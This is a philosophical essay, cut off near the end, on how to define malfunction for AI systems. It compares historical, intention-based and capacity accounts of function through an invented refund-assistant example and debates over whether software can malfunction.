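# Defining malfunction and failure for AI systems: historical and capacity accounts

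## What it takes to say that a system has malfunctioned

A thing malfunctions when it falls short of what it is for. Engineers apply the word to brakes and reactors, physicians apply it to hearts, and researchers and regulators now apply it to AI systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, puts both unreliable output and loss of human control under the heading "Risks from malfunctions". Saying that an AI system has malfunctioned means judging it against a standard. A stone that rolls downhill does not malfunction, because there is nothing it was supposed to do. Philosophers of biology and technology have argued for about fifty years about where such standards come from. Some derive them from the thing's past, and others from what it is able to do.

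### An invented case

Consider a hypothetical shop that uses a language-model assistant to answer customers' questions about refunds. As deployed, the assistant answers 90 of 100 test questions correctly. When an engineer adds the refund policy to the prompt (the text the model receives along with each question), it gets 97 of the same questions right. After further training on other refund questions, it gets 99. The company that made the assistant had specified that it should get 95 right, and the previous version got 85. During training, the company paid people to rate the model's answers, and these raters rewarded answers that sounded confident.

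Judged by the specification, at least some of the ten wrong answers seem to be malfunctions. They could also be called a limit, meaning something the assistant cannot do and nobody was entitled to expect of it, such as translating French in the case of a pocket calculator. Or they may be neither. At least seven of the ten were corrected once the policy text was in the prompt, so perhaps the assistant was able to answer those questions and the shop had not supplied the information it needed. The score of 90 is above the previous version's 85 but below the specified 95, the 97 that the same model scores with the policy text, and the 99 that it would score after further training. The raters, meanwhile, may have marked a wrong answer as good if its tone was confident.

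Whether a language model has malfunctioned depends partly on how developers built it. In pretraining, they run an enormous amount of text through the model and adjust it to get better at predicting what comes next. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months and produces a "base model" that has broad information but isn't trained for a particular task. Developers then train the model further. In supervised fine-tuning, they use a chosen set of examples, such as refund questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning, they reward desirable outputs and penalise undesirable ones, and human raters often judge which are which.

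According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), people who rate answers often prefer confident, fluent ones to hedged ones, and the reward model (a second model, which developers train on the ratings and then use to score outputs) learns the preference. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that training and evaluation procedures reward guessing over admitting uncertainty, much as an exam does when a blank answer earns nothing. If they are right, some of the ten wrong answers could be just what the training encouraged.

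### Item, standard, shortfall and conditions

Any claim of malfunction has four parts: an item, a standard, a shortfall from that standard, and the conditions under which someone judges the item. People often state only one or two of these, and much disagreement about whether something "really" malfunctioned arises because people fill in the rest differently.

All four appear in the definition of artefact malfunction in Baker's *The Metaphysics of Malfunction* (2009). She defines a malfunction as a failure to perform the intended function when performing it is physically possible and a competent operator is trying to use the artefact for that function under the conditions for which its makers designed it. *Malfunctioning Artifacts* (Toyoshima and Jansen, 2025) gives a thinner definition, on which an artefact is malfunctioning if and only if it has some function and does not perform it in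 the way it is supposed to. This leaves open where the "supposed to" comes from, whereas Baker bases it on somebody's intention. The thinner definition is the better starting point for comparing accounts, since they disagree about the source of the standard. Toyoshima and Jansen restrict their definition to material artefacts and set software aside. Applying it to a language model seems harmless for most purposes, though it is less obvious than with a car which item is being assessed.

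The term "refund assistant" can refer to the model or to the system that someone has built around it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. It also describes the common arrangement in which one company builds a customer-service chatbot on top of another company's system. The ten answers are the same whether we judge the model or the system. But the missing policy text is outside the model, whereas it is a part that somebody forgot to install if the item we are judging is everything the shop put on its website. In that case, the defect is in the item itself.

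A defect can belong to a type (a kind or design) or to a token (one individual item of that kind). Baker gives an example of each. The petrol tank of the Ford Pinto could explode on impact because of its design, so every car of that type shared the defect. The space shuttle Columbia broke up because one of its wings had been damaged at launch, so the defect belonged to that token. Copies of a language model are more alike than any two cars, since developers load the same parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) onto many servers. If one server held a corrupted copy that got 60 questions right while all the others got 90, comparing it with the others would be enough to identify it. But the ten errors in the refund case appear in every copy, so identifying them as errors requires a standard other than comparison among copies.

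The relevant standard comes from a thing's function, but many of a thing's effects are not its functions. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound, but a silent heart that pumped well would give a cardiologist little reason for concern. The refund assistant answers questions, uses electricity, shortens the telephone queue and sounds confident. People also use artefacts for purposes that have little to do with what they are for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the philosopher Beth Preston's example of plates, which are for holding food but work equally well as saucers under potted plants. "Malfunction" seems to apply only when a thing falls short of its proper function, the one that makes it what it is, so being too shallow to catch the water from a flowerpot does not make a plate defective.

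Writers on AI sometimes build the standard for an item into its definition. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini et al., 2024) defines advanced assistants as agents whose function is to plan and carry out actions for a user "in line with the user's expectations". By that definition, the maker's figure of 95 is irrelevant, and an assistant falls short if it gives a wrong answer to a customer who reasonably expected a correct one. But a customer may also expect a refund that the policy doesn't entitle them to. An assistant that correctly refuses the refund fails to meet that expectation while doing what the shop wanted. Someone therefore still has to decide whose expectations count, and which of them.

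The shortfall is usually a matter of degree. Garson and Piccinini (2014), in *Functions Must Be Performed at Appropriate Rates in Appropriate Situations*, make this point about living things. They judge a trait by whether it works at a rate that contributes adequately to survival or reproduction, in the situations where it typically makes that contribution. A heart that beats too slowly still pumps. Toyoshima and Jansen discuss a blunt knife, which still has cutting as one of its functions but cuts badly. For the refund assistant, the rate is the share of right answers, and someone has to say what share is enough. Once the maker has set that share at 95%, an assistant that exactly meets the specification will still give five wrong answers in every hundred on average, so no single wrong answer can show that it has fallen below. Ten wrong answers in a hundred do not quite prove it either, because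 an assistant whose true long-run rate is 95% will get 90 or fewer right in about 3% of such tests, if the questions are independent. The shop has fairly good evidence of a shortfall and could get better evidence by asking more questions.

A shortfall may also be an event or a standing state, which ordinary speech does not clearly distinguish. Toyoshima and Jansen repeat Jansen's earlier distinction between having a malfunction and being malfunctioning. A car with a fuel-soaked ignition plug has a malfunction even while it sits unused in the garage. It is malfunctioning only when someone turns the key and it does not start. Engineers similarly distinguish a failure, the event in which a system does not do what is required of it, from a fault, the internal state or defect that can cause a failure. When the assistant tells a customer that she has 30 days to return a coat and the policy gives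 her 14, that is a failure, at least by any standard that calls for correct answers. The fault, if there is one, is whatever in the assistant led it to say 30. That fault might have no effect for months if nobody asks about coats.

An item can also fail when nothing is wrong with it. Baker points out that a car with an empty tank is not malfunctioning when it will not start, since nobody intends cars to run without fuel. Similarly, a computer is not malfunctioning just because a two-year-old cannot get it to work. Toyoshima and Jansen add the example of a car chained to a massive block of concrete, since no car has the function of driving in spite of that. The circumstances in which a thing is supposed to be able to perform its function are its normal conditions, and whether a failure counts as a malfunction depends a great deal on how one describes them.

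In the refund case, the policy text could be an input the assistant is meant to have, like fuel in a car, or a crutch it should not need. If the maker's instructions tell every shop to put its own policy in the prompt, the score of 90 was obtained without a required input, and the score to compare with the specification is 97. If the maker sold the assistant as having already learned this shop's policy, it should manage without the text, and the score to compare is 90. Further training is harder to treat as a mere condition because it changes the model. It is more like fitting a new engine than filling a tank, though the line is not perfectly sharp for a product that its maker retrains every month. Some questions may be impossible for any assistant to get right, for example because the policy contradicts itself. Baker's requirement that the function be physically possible to perform, which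 she introduces to deal with perpetual-motion machines and magical amulets, suggests leaving such questions out of the count.

### Two families of account

On a historical account, a thing's past fixes its function. For living things, that past is natural selection, and a trait's function is the effect for which selection favoured it in earlier organisms. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, wings have the function of airfoils because earlier wings worked as airfoils and birds reproduced as a result. For artefacts, the relevant past may be what a designer intended, or what earlier copies did that led people to keep making them. For AI models, it also includes training. A function in this sense helps to explain why the thing is there. In the refund case, the relevant history is what the maker specified and what the raters rewarded, and perhaps the previous version with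 its 85, if the maker built the new assistant because of what the old one did well. What the assistant can do today is evidence of whether it performs its function, but does not determine what that function is.

On a capacity account, a thing's function is a capacity by which it contributes to what a larger system can do. Most versions go back to a definition that the philosopher Robert Cummins published in 1975. The function helps explain how the larger system works. For example, the shop can settle refund queries at midnight partly because the assistant can answer questions. A capacity is what a thing would do under stated conditions, so the figures of 90 and 97 measure two capacities of the same model, without the policy text and with it. The 99 measures what the model can do after further training. The raters' preferences matter only as a cause of the model's present capacities. Historical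 and capacity accounts are partly compatible. Preston, for example, accepts both kinds of function, so a plate can have a historical function when it holds dinner and a causal-role function when it sits under a flowerpot.

### What an account has to do

Garson (2016), in *What Is a Theory of Function Supposed to Do?*, lists three traditional requirements on a theory of biological function. It should distinguish functions from accidents, account for the explanatory side of function, and account for the normative side, meaning that a thing with a function is supposed to do something. For malfunction, the normative requirement has two parts.

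One requirement for saying that a system has malfunctioned is that a thing can have a function it cannot perform. A car with a ruined engine is still for driving, which is why its owner calls a mechanic. If a thing lost its function whenever it lost the ability to perform it, nothing could ever malfunction. Toyoshima and Jansen raise this difficulty for a theory that identifies functions with dispositions, which are tendencies to behave in a certain way in certain situations. On such a theory, a car that loses its disposition to drive also loses its function. Historical accounts face a similar problem when a thing has little history. A novel prototype that does not work has no line of successful ancestors, yet its inventor will say that it has failed.

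An account of malfunction should separate a system's function from its accidental effects, even when those effects are useful. The assistant's wrong answers might happen to deter customers from claiming refunds, and so save the shop money. It would be odd to conclude that the assistant's function is to mislead customers, or that it malfunctions whenever it answers correctly. That conclusion would be less odd if the shop's manager noticed the saving and renewed the contract because of it, and a good account should explain what has changed.

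An account of malfunction must also distinguish malfunction from unfavourable circumstances. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises her view, the philosopher Ruth Millikan holds that an artefact keeps its function even when damage or an unfavourable environment prevents it from performing. That looks right, but only damage makes for a malfunction in the ordinary sense, and an unplugged kettle is in perfect order. An account can therefore let functions outlast abilities and still have no way to tell a broken kettle from an unplugged one. To do that, it needs a description of normal conditions that doesn't depend on whether the artefact happened to work. If normal conditions are simply those in which the shop's assistant answers correctly, then they always include having the policy text, and every wrong answer shows only that something other than the assistant was at fault. If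 they are whatever conditions the shop happened to provide, then an assistant that was never given the policy text malfunctions when it answers wrongly, just as an unplugged kettle would count as broken.

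## Functions fixed by a history of selection

We need to know a kettle's function and its normal conditions to tell whether it is broken or just unplugged. Historical accounts define both by the kettle's history. Philosophers have developed these accounts most fully for the organs and behaviour of living things.

### How a past can set a standard

The philosopher Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. X has the function of doing Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z results from X's being there. Animals seem to have hearts because hearts pump blood, so pumping blood is the heart's function. Thumping also results from having a heart, but it isn't a function because it doesn't explain why animals have hearts.

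Wright's formula is too broad. If rust jams a bolt so tightly that no mechanic can remove the bolt to clean it, the rust is still there because it jams the bolt, but jamming the bolt is not the rust's function. The formula's "because" is also puzzling, since a heart's pumping today cannot have brought that heart into existence. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) objects that Wright refused to read "because X does Z" as a claim about what things like X did in the past. He therefore left unexplained how a fact about the present could cause something else in the present.

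Putting the verb in the past tense removes that puzzle. Suppose some early animals had organs that moved blood better than their rivals' did. Those animals left more offspring, which inherited the organs. After many generations, animals have hearts partly because earlier hearts pumped, so pumping is the heart's function. This is the selected effects theory, which Millikan and Karen Neander developed in the 1980s and 1990s. Neander's *Functions as Selected Effects* (2022, first printed in 1991) identifies a trait's proper function with the effect for which natural selection selected it. Most versions require recent selection, so a blind cave fish's remnant eyes no longer have the function of seeing.

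A diseased heart has the same ancestry as a healthy one, so it still has the function of pumping even if it can no longer pump. Garson explains that a trait's history determines whether it has a function, while its present condition determines only whether it can perform that function.

A history of selection sets a standard only in a thin sense. Millikan (2021), in *Biofunctions*, counts as a norm any measure from which actual things can depart, so even a numerical average is a norm. Falling short of a selected function need not be bad for anyone. Garson mentions, for example, that selection may favour sexual aggression in individual water striders. A strider that lacked this aggression would fall short of a function, but we would not think it any worse.

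A historical account of function must also distinguish between effects that always occur together. A polar bear's warm coat is also heavy, so bears with heavy coats left exactly as many offspring as bears with warm ones. Buller (1998), in *Etiological Theories of Function*, separates the two effects using a distinction from the philosopher Elliott Sober. There was selection *for* warmth, because warmth helped the bears survive and reproduce, but only selection *of* weight, which came along with it. A list of which bears did well would not show this difference, so drawing it requires working out what the coat contributed to the bear's life. Buller argues that this calls for the kind of analysis Cummins proposed, which explains what a system can do by what its parts can do. If he is right, a historical account depends on a capacity account applied to ancestors.

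An effect may be selected for without being a function. Some fruit flies carry a gene that disables sperm carrying the other version of the gene, so that in males with one copy it ends up in 95–99% of the working sperm. This effect explains why the gene survives, but biologists do not call it the gene's function. As Buller recounts, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith therefore requires that a trait also contribute to the fitness of the larger system that contains it.

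Buller thinks that a trait can have a function without having been selected for. Suppose that some step in the making of sperm and eggs has never varied because no mutation produced an alternative. Selection then had no variants to act on. On what Buller calls the strong theory, that step has no function, so it could not malfunction however badly it went wrong. On the weak theory, which he prefers, a trait need only be hereditary and have helped ancestors to survive or reproduce. The difference may affect many traits, since studies of wild populations have found selection on many bodily forms but on hardly any biochemical traits.

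### Functions acquired within a lifetime

Garson's theory is that a function is an activity that led to a trait's differential reproduction or its differential retention. Differential retention means that some items outlast others because of what they do. Retention matters because natural selection requires parents and offspring, but neurons have no offspring, and animals learn many of their useful habits. Some neurons last longer than others because of their shape or connections, and Garson argues that this is enough to give them new functions. He makes the same claim about an infant who learns by trial and error that a piercing cry attracts its father better than a softer one. The piercing cry persists because it attracts the father, so attracting him becomes its function, though the infant did not inherit the habit.

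An obvious objection is that this account gives functions to too many things, since many things last because of their properties. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, but a hard rock that wears away has not malfunctioned. Garson first replied that selection takes place in a population whose members affect one another's chances of lasting, and one rock's erosion does not affect another's. Critics then pointed out that rocks rolling down a mountain do affect one another's chances by colliding. He now requires that members affect one another by using a common resource, as animals do when they crowd around a pool. This excludes the rocks, and presumably the rust on the bolt. It is less clear what resource an infant's rival cries share, though it might be the father's attention.

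Brandon Conley, another philosopher of biology, argues that the extension was unnecessary because Millikan's theory already allows for "derived" functions, which an item gets from whatever produced it. If the brain has a mechanism whose function is to leave useful connections in place, a connection it leaves in place can have a function without having ancestors.

The choice between these routes affects what counts as failure, because a learned item may do something that the mechanism behind it was never selected to produce. The brain's reward system evolved to pursue things like food and sex. Garson accepts that in someone addicted to cocaine it may also have acquired the function of pursuing cocaine, to the exclusion of both. The system would then be performing one of its functions while failing at another. If it had only its evolved functions, it would simply be failing. The philosopher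 Harriet Fagerberg regards such conflicts as an objection to Garson's theory. He replies that they are an interesting consequence of it, and that the traditional theory has them too, since selection can favour a trait in individuals while working against it in groups.

### Defects and missing conditions

In Garson's view, a trait is dysfunctional only if its own constitution prevents it from performing its function in its normal conditions. Defining malfunction as the inability to do what selection favoured a trait for doing would be too broad. Garson gives the example of an unplugged toaster, which cannot toast but is not broken. Similarly, eyes behind a blindfold are not dysfunctional, nor is a heart that can't circulate blood because most of the blood has drained from a wound elsewhere in the body.

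This depends heavily on what "normal conditions" means, and Millikan shows how hard the phrase is to define without looking at history. Normal conditions can't be the ones in which a thing works properly, because "properly" is the word we are trying to explain. They aren't average conditions either. If someone threw every mouse except one, whom she calls Amos, into outer space, the average mouse would be in a vacuum, and Amos's main disposition "under normal conditions" would be to explode. Normal conditions also aren't the ones in which a mouse would do best, since those include a world without cats.

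She answers that the normal conditions for a mouse are at least those in which earlier mice's dispositions helped them survive. Garson takes a similar view. This lets historical accounts distinguish a broken system from one that is only unplugged, because the conditions in which the behaviour of Amos's ancestors worked don't depend on whether his own works today.

The line between a defect and a missing condition is not perfectly sharp. A problem inside a thing is not always a defect in it. If a crumb keeps a toaster's lever from popping up, most people would shake it out without concluding that the toaster was defective. Someone has to decide what is part of a thing's constitution and what merely happens to be inside it.

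### Describing what selection favoured

Newly hatched goslings imprint on the first large moving object they see, becoming attached to it and following it around. Garson discusses goslings that imprinted on a scientist's boots. Something went wrong if the function of imprinting is to make a gosling follow its mother, but imprinting worked perfectly if its function is to make a gosling follow the first large moving object it sees. The history of selection seems to support both descriptions. Earlier goslings followed the first large moving object they saw, and this helped them because the object was nearly always their mother.

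Millikan argues that most biological traits have a series of functions, each of which helps to bring about the next, and that none of them is *the* function of the trait. A heart beats, which circulates the blood, which carries oxygen to the tissues. Garson would keep only the effect closest to the trait, so that the heart's function is to beat. One of his reasons is that a diagnosis should show a doctor where to intervene. If a broken rib makes it hard to breathe, the doctor should treat the rib, not the lungs. He also wants a diagnosis to be informative. If the heart's function were to circulate blood, saying that the heart was not performing it would leave open whether the fault was in the heart or in a torn artery.

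Biologists usually identify a trait's function with a less immediate effect. They say that the function of a zebra's stripes is to deter biting flies, an example Garson himself uses to explain what a function is. The stripes' most immediate effect is to reflect light in a certain way, and deterring flies is a later result. Garson has elsewhere attributed such usage to loose talk, but that seems a serious concession, since his theory is supposed to fit the way biologists ascribe functions.

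This concession may also be unnecessary. Suppose the function of imprinting is to make goslings follow their mothers. The goslings that followed the boots then failed to do what they were supposed to do, but conditions were abnormal, since in the past the first large moving object was generally a goose. Their imprinting mechanism was not defective, just as a toaster is not defective because it is unplugged. So we can use the description of the function to decide whether there was a failure, and then examine the gosling's constitution to decide whether a defect caused it. A doctor who keeps these questions separate can say that the heart's function is to circulate blood and still look for the fault in the artery.

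Harder cases arise when conditions change permanently. If biting flies evolved so that stripes no longer deterred them, every zebra's stripes would fail at their function even though the zebras had not changed. Garson would not count this as a dysfunction, but some philosophers, who take functions to be selected dispositions, would.

### Whether a defective heart is still a heart

Millikan argues that a diseased heart belongs in the same category as healthy hearts because of its descent. Resemblance is not enough, since a piece of driftwood may look exactly like an oar without being one. Nor is it required, since a can opener built on a totally new principle is still a can opener, even if it doesn't work.

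Paul Sheldon Davies, a philosopher critical of historical accounts, argued in 2000 that descent cannot make a heart that is unable to pump count as malfunctioning. The theory explains the spread of hearts by the success of those that pumped. Selection therefore favoured hearts with the capacity to pump, and this capacity defines the functional kind. A heart that cannot pump does not belong to that kind, so the standard of pumping doesn't apply to it. It is no more malfunctioning than a kidney that doesn't pump blood. A defender might say that "heart" covers all hearts, working or not. Davies would then object that the defender has changed the word's meaning, from the hearts whose success explains the function to any heart that is supposed to have it.

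Ema Sullivan-Bissett first replies that Davies's objection applies, at most, to items that were defective from the start. A heart that pumped for sixty years and then stopped did have the capacity that selection favoured, and Davies gives no argument that an item must keep this capacity to remain in the kind.

To deal with those, she sets two conditions for belonging to a functional kind:

- The item has one of a range of physical structures, which she suggests we might pick out by how far the item's genetic development departs from that of ancestors that performed the function.
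- The item descends from at least one ancestor that had a structure in the range, was able to perform the function, and was selected for performing it.

People with Holt-Oram syndrome, a rare condition caused by mutations in a single gene, often have a defect in the wall between the two sides of the heart. Their hearts meet the structural condition because they developed in nearly the same way as working hearts, and the historical condition because they descend from hearts that selection favoured for pumping. They can therefore malfunction. A shapeless lump of tissue in the heart's place would fail the structural condition and would not be a heart. A lung also fails the structural condition, although people inherit their lungs from ancestors who had hearts.

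This seems to answer the charge that the word "heart" changes its meaning. The success of working hearts led to the production of more hearts, and it is consistent to say that some of these were defective. The account is weaker on the range of structures it allows a heart to have. Sullivan-Bissett holds that the width of this range depends on what selection actually favoured and that philosophers cannot fix it in advance. This is reasonable but leaves borderline cases between a very bad heart and no heart.

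Davies also has a more basic doubt, which she deliberately leaves aside, about whether descent from successful ancestors could impose a standard on anything. Millikan's thin notion of a norm partly answers this, since ancestors can supply a measure from which their descendants depart. But they supply only a measure, so anyone who thinks that a diseased heart *ought* to pump, in a sense that gives a doctor a reason to act, needs another source for that reason.

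### The accidental duplicate

Something could also have the right structure and no history. In a thought experiment published by the philosopher Donald Davidson in 1987, lightning strikes a swamp, disintegrates a man and turns a dead tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, has an organ that pumps blood just as the man's heart did. On the selected effects theory, this organ has no function because it has no ancestors, so it would not be malfunctioning even if it stopped and Swampman died.

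Many people find this absurd, but Millikan accepts it, writing of a similar double that it "falls under no norms". She compares the organ in its chest to fool's gold, which competent English speakers have often mistaken for gold. Her definition of function is meant to be like the chemist's definition of gold as the element with atomic number 79. It describes what underlies the cases we actually meet, and a superficial resemblance to those cases is no reason to revise it. She adds that in the real world nothing as intricate as a human body has ever come about without a history of selection. Complex, well-fitted parts are therefore excellent evidence of function, much as red litmus paper is evidence of acid, but they are not what makes something have a function.

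The same defence answers an older objection. William Harvey discovered what the heart is for in the seventeenth century, when nobody knew about natural selection, so he can hardly have meant that selection had favoured it for pumping. Millikan replies that this matters only to someone analysing the concept of function. Harvey could know what the heart was for without knowing about selection, just as people knew what water was long before they knew about hydrogen.

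Neander cannot give this reply, because she defends the selected effects theory as an analysis of a concept and argues that Millikan was wrong to rest her case on rejecting that kind of analysis. Harvey need not be a problem for her if the concept is that of modern biologists, who, unlike him, know about natural selection. Swampman is a harder case, because her definition also denies his organs any function, and she has to hold that the biologists' concept does too. A biologist who opened his chest would surely say at once what the organ was for. Neander could answer that the biologist would be assuming that Swampman had parents, and would have to reconsider on learning that lightning created him. It is hard to know whether biologists would in fact change their minds, since their work has never required them to decide.

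## Functions fixed by what designers and users intend

A new prototype, like Swampman, has no ancestors, but it can still fail because its inventor meant it to do something. So an intention can set the standard for an artefact. This is still a historical account, because the inventor had the intention before anyone could see what the prototype would do. Franssen points out in *The normativity of artefacts* that many of the first jet engines were still jet engines even though they exploded or collapsed within seconds of ignition.

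### Intentions and use plans

Koslicki, in *Artifacts and the Limits of Agentive Authority*, describes a family of accounts on which an artefact is what its original author (its inventor, designer or maker) intended it to be. Baker holds a view of this kind. She compares functions to debts and driving licences, which could not exist if nobody had beliefs or intentions, but she considers functions no less real for that. When a driver presses the brake pedal and the car doesn't slow down, she holds that a malfunction has happened in the world, and not merely in our way of describing some particles.

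Baker requires that an artefact's function be physically possible to perform, so not every badly designed device that falls short of its designer's aim malfunctions. A designer may overlook how much pressure a gas will be under, and the device malfunctions when it explodes after a few seconds. A perpetual motion machine does not malfunction when it fails to produce perpetual motion, because nothing could produce it, and the mechanism may still do exactly what the designer planned.

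Her definition also refers to a competent operator and to the conditions for which somebody designed the artefact, but she doesn't explain how to tell who is competent or which conditions count. *Technical Functions* (Houkes and Vermaas 2010) analyses using and designing in terms of plans, and its idea of a use plan fills much of this gap. As Franssen describes it, a use plan contains the operations that should bring about the result an artefact is for, and the circumstances and skills they require. An electric drill needs a live socket, and a chainsaw needs a user with enough strength and training. The use plan for a kettle includes plugging it in, so a kettle isn't broken just because it doesn't boil water when unplugged. The plan describes normal conditions in a way that doesn't depend on whether the kettle works today.

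The use plan for an AI model has larger gaps than the one for a clinical thermometer, whose maker can rule out ovens in a sentence. The maker of an assistant that accepts any text cannot list in advance the questions people will ask, so in many situations nobody will have intended anything in particular. A general intention, such as that the assistant should answer refund questions correctly, covers some of these situations. It helps less when a customer asks whether she should sue the shop.

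### Reasons not to use a thing

A history of selection does not by itself give anyone a reason to treat a diseased heart. Franssen instead defines malfunction in terms of reasons. On his analysis, to call something a malfunctioning drill is to say that it has features that give a person a reason not to use it for drilling. The reason applies only to that purpose, so a burnt-out iron can still make a good paperweight. The reason also need not be decisive, since a bank robber whose gun has jammed may still take it along, expecting that waving it will be enough.

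Franssen's account of malfunction combines an artefact's history with its present features. A malfunctioning drill, for example, is a drill because of its history, and its present features give us good reason not to drill with it. We also have good reason not to fly in a sugar cube, but a sugar cube is not a malfunctioning aeroplane, and on Franssen's account this is because nobody designed it as one.

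Franssen also finds a moral element in artefact function. Most people who use a complicated artefact cannot tell from its construction whether it will work, so they rely on the fact that somebody designed it for the purpose. Franssen argues that a designer's predictions about how the artefact will behave therefore have the force of a promise to the buyer, and that the designer morally ought to have good grounds for them. If someone sits on a cardboard box and it collapses, only the sitter is to blame, but the maker of a chair owes the buyer good grounds for predicting that it will hold. An artefact is thus supposed to work in a much stronger sense than a heart is supposed to pump because of what ancestral hearts did. The same obligation applies naturally to a company that sells an AI system with a stated accuracy.

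### Dysfunction and misfunction

*On malfunctioning software* (Floridi, Fresco and Primiero, 2014) divides malfunction into dysfunction and misfunction. A token, or individual item, dysfunctions if and only if it is less reliable or less effective in performing its function than one justifiably expects of tokens of its type. A car's starter motor with a few missing teeth is unreliable because it occasionally fails to start the engine, and a cracked windscreen wiper is ineffective because it leaves streaks. Dysfunction depends on what the token can do rather than what happened on one occasion, so an anti-aircraft missile can miss without dysfunctioning. A token misfunctions if it does its job but with avoidable harmful side effects.

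The comparison with the type has an odd consequence when the design itself is bad. Suppose a manufacturer designs a pen so badly that it hardly writes on most kinds of paper. Each pen writes as well as one can expect of that design, so no individual pen dysfunctions. Floridi and colleagues accept this and call the design bad instead. Baker doesn't have to accept it, because she counts defective design as a source of malfunction.

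Misfunction covers artefacts that do their job but also do some harm. Floridi and colleagues discuss a film camera, which its manufacturer recalled, that took good pictures but overheated and could burn the photographer. They also discuss a gas oven that cooked food properly but scorched the kitchen floor because it lacked an adequate heat shield.

Floridi and colleagues prefer to treat the absence of harms such as burns as a constraint on how a camera performs its function. One could instead define the function as taking pictures *without burning anyone*, which would make the overheating camera dysfunctional. They reply that the list of harms to exclude would never end, because a camera should also not emit foul smells or interfere with other appliances. This seems right for harms that nobody thought of. It is less convincing where a designer has written a particular limit into the specification,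 such as that an assistant must never reveal one customer's address to another. Whether to call that limit part of the function or a constraint looks rather arbitrary, though a breach is a malfunction either way.

Deciding which side effects count as malfunctions is harder. Every petrol car pollutes, which gives people some reason not to drive it, so by Franssen's definition every petrol car is malfunctioning. If we require the reason to be decisive, we exclude the exhaust, but we also exclude a horrible squeal that the owner puts up with, even though a car that squeals like that is plainly malfunctioning. Floridi and colleagues therefore ask whether the effect is avoidable, as a car's squeal or an oven's scorching of the floor is, but a petrol car's exhaust is not.

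Their definitions of misfunction build this in. A token misfunctions if and only if using it produces a side effect that gives one a reason not to use it, and normal tokens of the same type do not produce that effect. A type misfunctions if and only if:

- using its tokens typically produces a certain kind of side effect;
- people have a reason not to use those tokens because of it; and
- there are, in principle, comparable types with the same function that do not produce it.

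A manufacturer can repair a misfunctioning token but has to recall a misfunctioning type. The alternatives must also be available without extraordinary effort, so the standard changes with technology. Floridi and colleagues expected that people might come to regard exhaust fumes as a misfunction once cleaner vehicles were widely available at a similar cost. An old car would then begin to misfunction without having changed. This is strange for a car, but perhaps acceptable for AI products, whose buyers tolerate less whenever a better model appears.

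### Why copies of a program cannot fall short of their type

Floridi and colleagues use these definitions to argue that software cannot dysfunction. Suppose a programmer means to write a program that multiplies two numbers but mistakenly writes one that adds them. Every copy adds, and no copy is less reliable than the others, so none is worse than expected for its type. The programmer made the error, and each copy works correctly as a copy of the program the programmer wrote.

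They argue similarly that no copy can misfunction on its own. In 2008 the makers of the online game EVE Online released a patch containing a file with the same name as one Windows used to start up, and several thousand computers would not start as a result. Every copy of the patch had this defect, so there was no normal copy to compare a bad one with. They allow that a type of software can misfunction, but only by comparison with another type. If one word processor restarts whenever a user switches from English to Hebrew and indents the text, and a comparable word processor does not, the first is a misfunctioning type. They regard even this as a loose way of describing a design error.

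If Floridi and colleagues are right, Millikan is wrong to hold that the members of any functional category can be defective. Other philosophers speak freely of software malfunction. Fagerberg (2022) quotes Wakefield, who writes on mental disorder, as holding that a software malfunction need not be a hardware malfunction. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because Floridi and colleagues also accept that a program can go wrong on sound hardware, though they call the result a design error.

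De Haas and Houkes (2025) reply more directly in *Can't Software Malfunction?*. They argue that the case against software malfunction presupposes that a program is self-contained and completely controls the machine that runs it. Modern software depends on other people's libraries, compilers and operating systems. De Haas (2025) summarises the point by saying that when something goes wrong, there is generally no single clear answer to what failed, why, and who could have anticipated it. In the EVE Online case, de Haas and Houkes put part of the blame on Windows for allowing the patch to interfere with an important file. Buda, Manganini and Primiero (2025) answer in *A Philosophical Framework for Data-Driven Miscomputations* that this only moves the blame from one group of software engineers to another.

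Floridi and colleagues show that we cannot discover a design error by comparing identical copies of a program, but it doesn't follow that the copies work correctly. If the programmer's intention fixes the program's function, a program that adds when it was meant to multiply fails to perform its function, however many copies share the defect. Floridi and colleagues' conclusion follows only if we judge each copy by the code as written, and a user who wanted multiplication has no reason to accept that standard.

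### Copies of a trained model

The argument is fairly strong for language models, because copies of a model share the same parameters. The copies may answer the same question differently, since developers usually set models to generate words partly at random. But under the same settings they have the same long-run rate of correct answers, so none dysfunctions compared with the others.

The corrupted copy of the refund assistant, which gets only 60 questions right, is a harder case for Floridi and colleagues. Suppose a memory error on its server caused the damage. They consider a similar case, in which a scratched CD-ROM corrupts one instruction of a program, and are inclined to blame the hardware, though they admit that this is debatable. Blaming the hardware explains how the model was damaged, but the damage is now in the model's parameters. If an engineer moved them to a perfect machine,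 the model would still get only 60 questions right.

It is reasonable to call the corrupted file a defective copy of the same model, because it descends from a working copy and keeps nearly all of its structure. If so, a token of software can dysfunction. A defender of the thesis could object that the file is no longer a copy of that model, since its numbers are different. This objection resembles Davies's argument that a heart that cannot pump is not really a heart, and Sullivan-Bissett's reply to Davies answers it on the same grounds of descent and structure.

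A compressed copy is harder to judge than a corrupted one. Engineers often store each parameter with fewer digits so that a model will run on cheaper hardware, though this may make it less accurate. Suppose every compressed copy of the refund assistant gets 86, with no accidental damage. None of them falls short of the compressed type, but all fall short of the full-size model. Which type to judge a copy by depends on what one justifiably expects. If the shop chose the compressed version because it was cheap, it should expect 86. If the maker sold the shop the full-size model and then switched to the compressed one without saying so, the shop may justifiably expect 90. The files could be identical in both cases, but the shop's expectations differ because of what the maker led it to believe, as Franssen's idea of a promise would suggest.

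### Errors in systems built from data

When a programmer writes addition instead of multiplication, the error is in a written instruction, but nobody writes down the rule by which a language model answers refund questions. Buda and colleagues argue that a trained model has no functional specification of its own, because its behavior emerges from the training data. They therefore assess a larger system made up of the training data, the training procedure and the resulting model, and find three kinds of error in it.

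Design errors occur when the data or the training procedure is inconsistent or incomplete. For example, an engineer might forget to set the batch size (the number of examples a model processes between adjustments) and so train the model with an unsuitable default.

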